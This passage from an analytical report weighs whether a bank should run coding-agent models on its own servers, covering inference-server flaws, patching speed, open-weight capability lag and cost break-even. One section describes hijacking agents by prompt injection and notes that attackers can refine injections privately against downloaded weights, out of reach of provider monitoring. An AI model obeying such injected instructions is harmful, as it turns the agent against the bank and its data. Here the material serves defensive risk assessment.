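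In November 2025, the security company Oligo traced one security flaw through several such programs. Parts of a model server on different machines exchange messages, and these programs unpacked the messages in a way that could run code hidden inside them. Meta had fixed the flaw in its own software in 2024, but it had spread to vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, partly because developers had copied each other's code. Most of the projects fixed it, but Oligo considered SGLang's fix incomplete. Because the flaw affected messages between machines in a cluster, an attacker first needed access to the bank's internal network, which a hijacked agent in a poorly isolated sandbox could have.

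NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, has also had flaws that exposed the host machine. In 2024, Wiz found one that let a malicious container image reach the host's files. NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and it issued a second in early 2025. That July, Wiz reported a separate flaw that gave a malicious image full control of the host. Both flaws matter most to companies that let customers run their own containers on shared processors. If the bank runs only images it built itself, an attacker would have to tamper with one of them first. The bank shouldn't put sandboxes for generated code on the same machines as its model.

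Some flaws expose less, such as one that would prevent an operator from seeing the state of its processors, described in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026). Others expose the data the bank wanted to protect. According to Cornelißen, strangers could read parts of the server's memory in versions of Ollama before 0.17.1. A model server's memory can contain recent prompts.

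Gateways are an even better target because they hold keys to several models. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes real attacks on exposed AI systems, including the LiteLLM gateway, in which attackers collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

### How quickly operators patch

Hosted providers' inference software has flaws too, but the providers install the fixes. When the bank runs the software, its own staff have to notice the fix, test it and restart a service that hundreds of colleagues are using.

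Nobody has published good figures on how fast organisations patch private model servers, and the closest evidence covers other software. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Censys study that followed exposed business systems from January 2024 to May 2026. Operators of Jenkins, a tool that builds and tests software, moved 5–9% of their servers to a newer version each month, and announcements of flaws made little difference. If the same share of the remaining servers moved each month, half would still run the old version after 7 to 14 months.

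For the file-transfer product Cleo, the typical upgrade rate was 1.9% a month until a ransomware gang began claiming attacks. By January 2025, 63% of the servers that Censys saw again had moved to a newer version. Operators can patch quickly when they are frightened enough, but by then some have already lost data.

Censys also looked at n8n, a program that connects AI agents to other services and stores the passwords for those services. Of the exposed n8n servers that reported their version, 76.1% ran a version with at least one critical flaw. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, adds that this doesn't prove attackers could exploit them, since a flaw may depend on settings that a scanner can't see. The sample also leaves out every server behind a firewall, and people who leave a server open may be slower to patch it.

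Slow patching is becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per release. vLLM and SGLang publish their fixes in the same way, so an attacker can study a fix before the bank installs it.

A provider can be slow to patch too. OpenAI left a publicly known kernel flaw unpatched on its package server for weeks, with the results described earlier. But a bank should compare a provider's record with its own team's, and its existing servers are good evidence of how quickly that team patches. If those servers usually get critical fixes within days, a model server probably will too.

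### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. The lag depends on what they test.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models between January and May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. On these figures, a bank that refuses to use a Chinese model waits nearly three months longer for the same ability.

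Other tests show longer lags. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind (CAISI). The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle the bank's unpublished code.

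| What was tested | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, according to Epoch AI |
| Many benchmarks combined | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, according to Raschka |
| CAISI's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Private benchmarks | Several | 8–10 months |
| Cyber security tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

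The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, Britain's AISI found a smaller gap on short security tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it (AISI). Longer security tests are more relevant here because they resemble an agent's work, with many steps and tools. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same while both open-weight and closed models have improved.

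A lag in months doesn't measure how much work the bank would lose. On the Epoch index, four months corresponded to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models began to improve twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would double to 16 points.

For the overdraft-fee bug, the lag may not matter. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and coding agents were already repairing ordinary bugs by then. The lag matters more for long tasks, such as moving the whole payments system to a new programming language, where a weaker model makes more mistakes that somebody has to find.

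The strongest open-weight models are also very large. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the graphics memory of a server with eight H200 processors, which is about 1.1 terabytes. A bank with one such server would have to choose a smaller model, and would then be further behind than these estimates suggest.

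### How far on-premises Gemini trails hosted Gemini

A proprietary model that the bank runs on its own hardware isn't necessarily closer to the best models than an open-weight one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that Google's documentation listed for connected Gemini in June 2026, scores 140.4 on the Epoch AI index. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released as a hosted model in May, scores 156.3. This 16-point difference is twice the average gap between open-weight and closed models.

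Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, so a bank that bought connected Gemini for its quality could have downloaded a higher-scoring model for free. The margins of error on these scores span about ten points, but those of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which SiliconANGLE listed for Google's on-premises platform in 2025, also scores lower than Kimi K2.6, at 146.7.

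For customers who can use the preview of newer Flash models, the gap between hosted and on-premises models may have nearly closed. A buyer should therefore have the contract specify the model version and how soon each on-premises release will follow the hosted one.

### Resistance to prompt injection

A weaker model may also be easier to hijack, in which case the bank would remove the risk from the API but increase the risk from the agent's tools. In simulated tasks that CAISI ran in 2025, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model followed malicious instructions about 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American models.

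Those models are old now, and the newer evidence is mixed. CAISI found GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But GLM-5.2 could still be well behind the best hosted models. Almost no injections succeeded against those in the CaMeL tests described earlier.

Open weights also help the attacker prepare. Someone who knows which model the bank uses can download it, try thousands of injections in private and use only the one that works. With a hosted model, each attempt would pass through the provider's systems, which might detect it. The bank can change its agent's instructions and add its own filters, so an attack that works in private might fail against the real system, but the bank can't rely on that.

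The bank would therefore need tighter limits on an in-house agent's tools than on a hosted agent's until someone tests the two models side by side. This weakens the case for moving in-house when an organisation's agents read a lot of text from strangers, such as customers' emails or public web pages. The risk is much lower for an agent that reads only the bank's own code.

### When owning the hardware is cheaper

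Suppose the bank would use *T* million tokens a month, and a hosted model would cost *P* dollars per million. Owning the hardware costs the same when

*T* × *P* = *D* + *E* + *S*

where *D* is the monthly depreciation of the hardware, *E* is power and cooling, and *S* is staff. Above that volume, ownership is cheaper, as long as the hardware can handle the work.

For example, if a server with eight H200 processors costs $360,000 and lasts four years, *D* is $7,500 a month. If it draws 13 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, *E* is about $1,400 a month. Adding one engineer at $20,000 a month, including overheads, brings the total to about $28,900 a month. These inputs are round assumptions that a bank should replace with its own quotes.

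The hosted price has to be for a similar model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, a reasonable match for GLM-5.2, at $1.75 per million new input tokens, $0.175 per million cached input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Coding agents mostly resend old text, and only about 11% of the bytes sent in 0xkato's recordings were new. If 87% of the bank's tokens are cached input, 10% are new input and 3% are output, a million tokens cost about 75 cents.

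At $0.75 per million tokens, $28,900 a month buys about 38.5 billion tokens, which is the break-even volume. About 120 developers would reach it if each started five sessions on each of 21 working days. A session with 50 requests of 60,000 tokens each uses 3 million tokens, so each developer would use 315 million a month.

But the server must also be able to serve them when they are at work. Assume that at full load it can process 130 billion tokens a month in this mix, which means writing about 1,500 tokens a second. The cost per million then depends on utilisation, the share of that capacity the bank really uses:

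| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens on the bank's server | Compared with $0.75 for the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.22 | Much cheaper |
| 50% | $0.44 | Cheaper |
| 30% | $0.74 | About equal |
| 24% (full load, but only in office hours) | $0.93 | Dearer |
| 10% | $2.22 | Three times the price |
| 5% | $4.45 | Six times the price |

A server that is full during the 40 office hours and idle otherwise is in use for only 24% of the week, so it loses money, and the 120 developers would be waiting in a queue during the day. Agents that work overnight, for instance running large test suites or reviewing old code, would solve both problems.

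Growth helps too, because one engineer can look after more than one server. Two servers used only in office hours break even at about 160 developers. But a bank that needs somebody on call at all hours might employ five engineers, and would then need about seven servers and 700 developers to break even.

Whether running a model in-house saves money depends more on which hosted service the bank would otherwise use than on the price of hardware. Instead of buying GPT-5.2, a bank can rent an open-weight model from a specialised host. In July 2026, the cheapest prominent open-weight model cost about 90% less than GPT-5.2. At that price, the bank's own server would be more expensive even at full load. The comparison is a little unfair, since such cheap models are small and the bank's server could also run them faster. Still, a host can keep its processors busy day and night with many customers'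 work, which gives it a cost advantage a single bank can rarely match.

A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task if it needs more of them. In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for a similar level of performance. If the bank's own model needed 1.5 times as many tokens per task, the break-even utilisation would rise from 30% to about 44%.

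Published cost studies vary for the same reasons. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated in 2025 that hardware for small models could pay for itself within a few months, while hardware for large models could take from a few months to more than five years, depending on the hosted service it replaced. Lenovo, which sells servers, published a comparison the same year in which an eight-processor machine paid for itself after about a year. The comparison assumed continuous use and measured the cost of buying a server against renting one, not against paying per token. At 24% utilisation, the machine would take about four years to pay for itself, by which time the bank would be looking to replace it.

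Studies that leave out staff costs make owning the hardware look much cheaper. Without the engineer's salary, the break-even volume in the case above falls from 38.5 to 12 billion tokens. A bank that already runs graphics processors for fraud detection might fairly count only part of that salary, but a firm that has never run them would have to count all of it.

### What organisations say about moving

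Surveys suggest that privacy and control matter more than cost to organisations that want AI on their own premises, but most of these surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Broadcom, whose VMware software runs private data centres, surveyed 1,800 senior IT managers for a 2025 report and found that security was the main reason for moving work out of public clouds. The report covered computing in general as well as AI.

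In the same year, McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders about open-source AI. Of those surveyed, 60% said it cost less to introduce than comparable proprietary tools, and 62% worried about its security. The security figure is more credible than the cost figure because Mozilla promotes open-source software.

Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models' share of American companies' use of language models fell from 19% to 11% in 2025. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and gains if hosted models win, and its figures predate the best open-weight models of 2026. Even so, many managers who say they want control evidently still pay for a better model. Many companies also rent open-weight models from a host, so open-weight use isn't the same as on-premises use.

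### Which organisations gain from moving

A bank that runs the model in-house loses the provider's monitoring for misuse. Its own security team could monitor the model, but would see only the bank's traffic, so it couldn't recognise an attack from seeing it used on other customers.

In return, the bank can keep using a model version that works. A hosted provider may change or retire a model, and the bank then has to retest its agents, but nobody can withdraw weights that the bank has already downloaded. AISI counts this as a danger, though, because developers can't recall a model that turns out to be harmful.

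The evidence most clearly favours moving in-house for organisations that aren't allowed to send their data to any provider. A defence agency with an isolated network can't use a hosted model, so it should compare an on-premises model with having none. By that comparison, a model six months or even a year behind the best hosted one is a large gain, and the cost per token matters little.

Moving in-house also suits large organisations with steady work, staff who already run such hardware, and a record of patching within days. Jobs that a small model can do well, such as sorting millions of documents overnight, are good candidates because they keep the server busy at low cost and don't need the newest model. A software company with 700 developers is also a good candidate if the open-weight model is good enough for most of their tasks.

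Moving in-house would probably increase exposure for a firm with 20 developers and no security team. The firm would pay several times as much per token for a weaker model, running on a server that no one monitors at night. Moving in-house probably wouldn't help a company that is mainly worried about agents deleting files or uploading data either, because those risks come from the agents' tools and would remain.

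In cases between these, an organisation can work out what it would pay for confidentiality. Suppose the bank moves only its 30-developer payments team to one server. The team's tokens would cost about $7,100 a month from a hosted provider, while the server and its engineer would cost $28,900. The bank would be paying about $262,000 extra a year to keep the payments code away from a provider. That could be reasonable if the code would help a thief find a way into the payments system, but hard to defend if the bank's contractors already have copies on their laptops.
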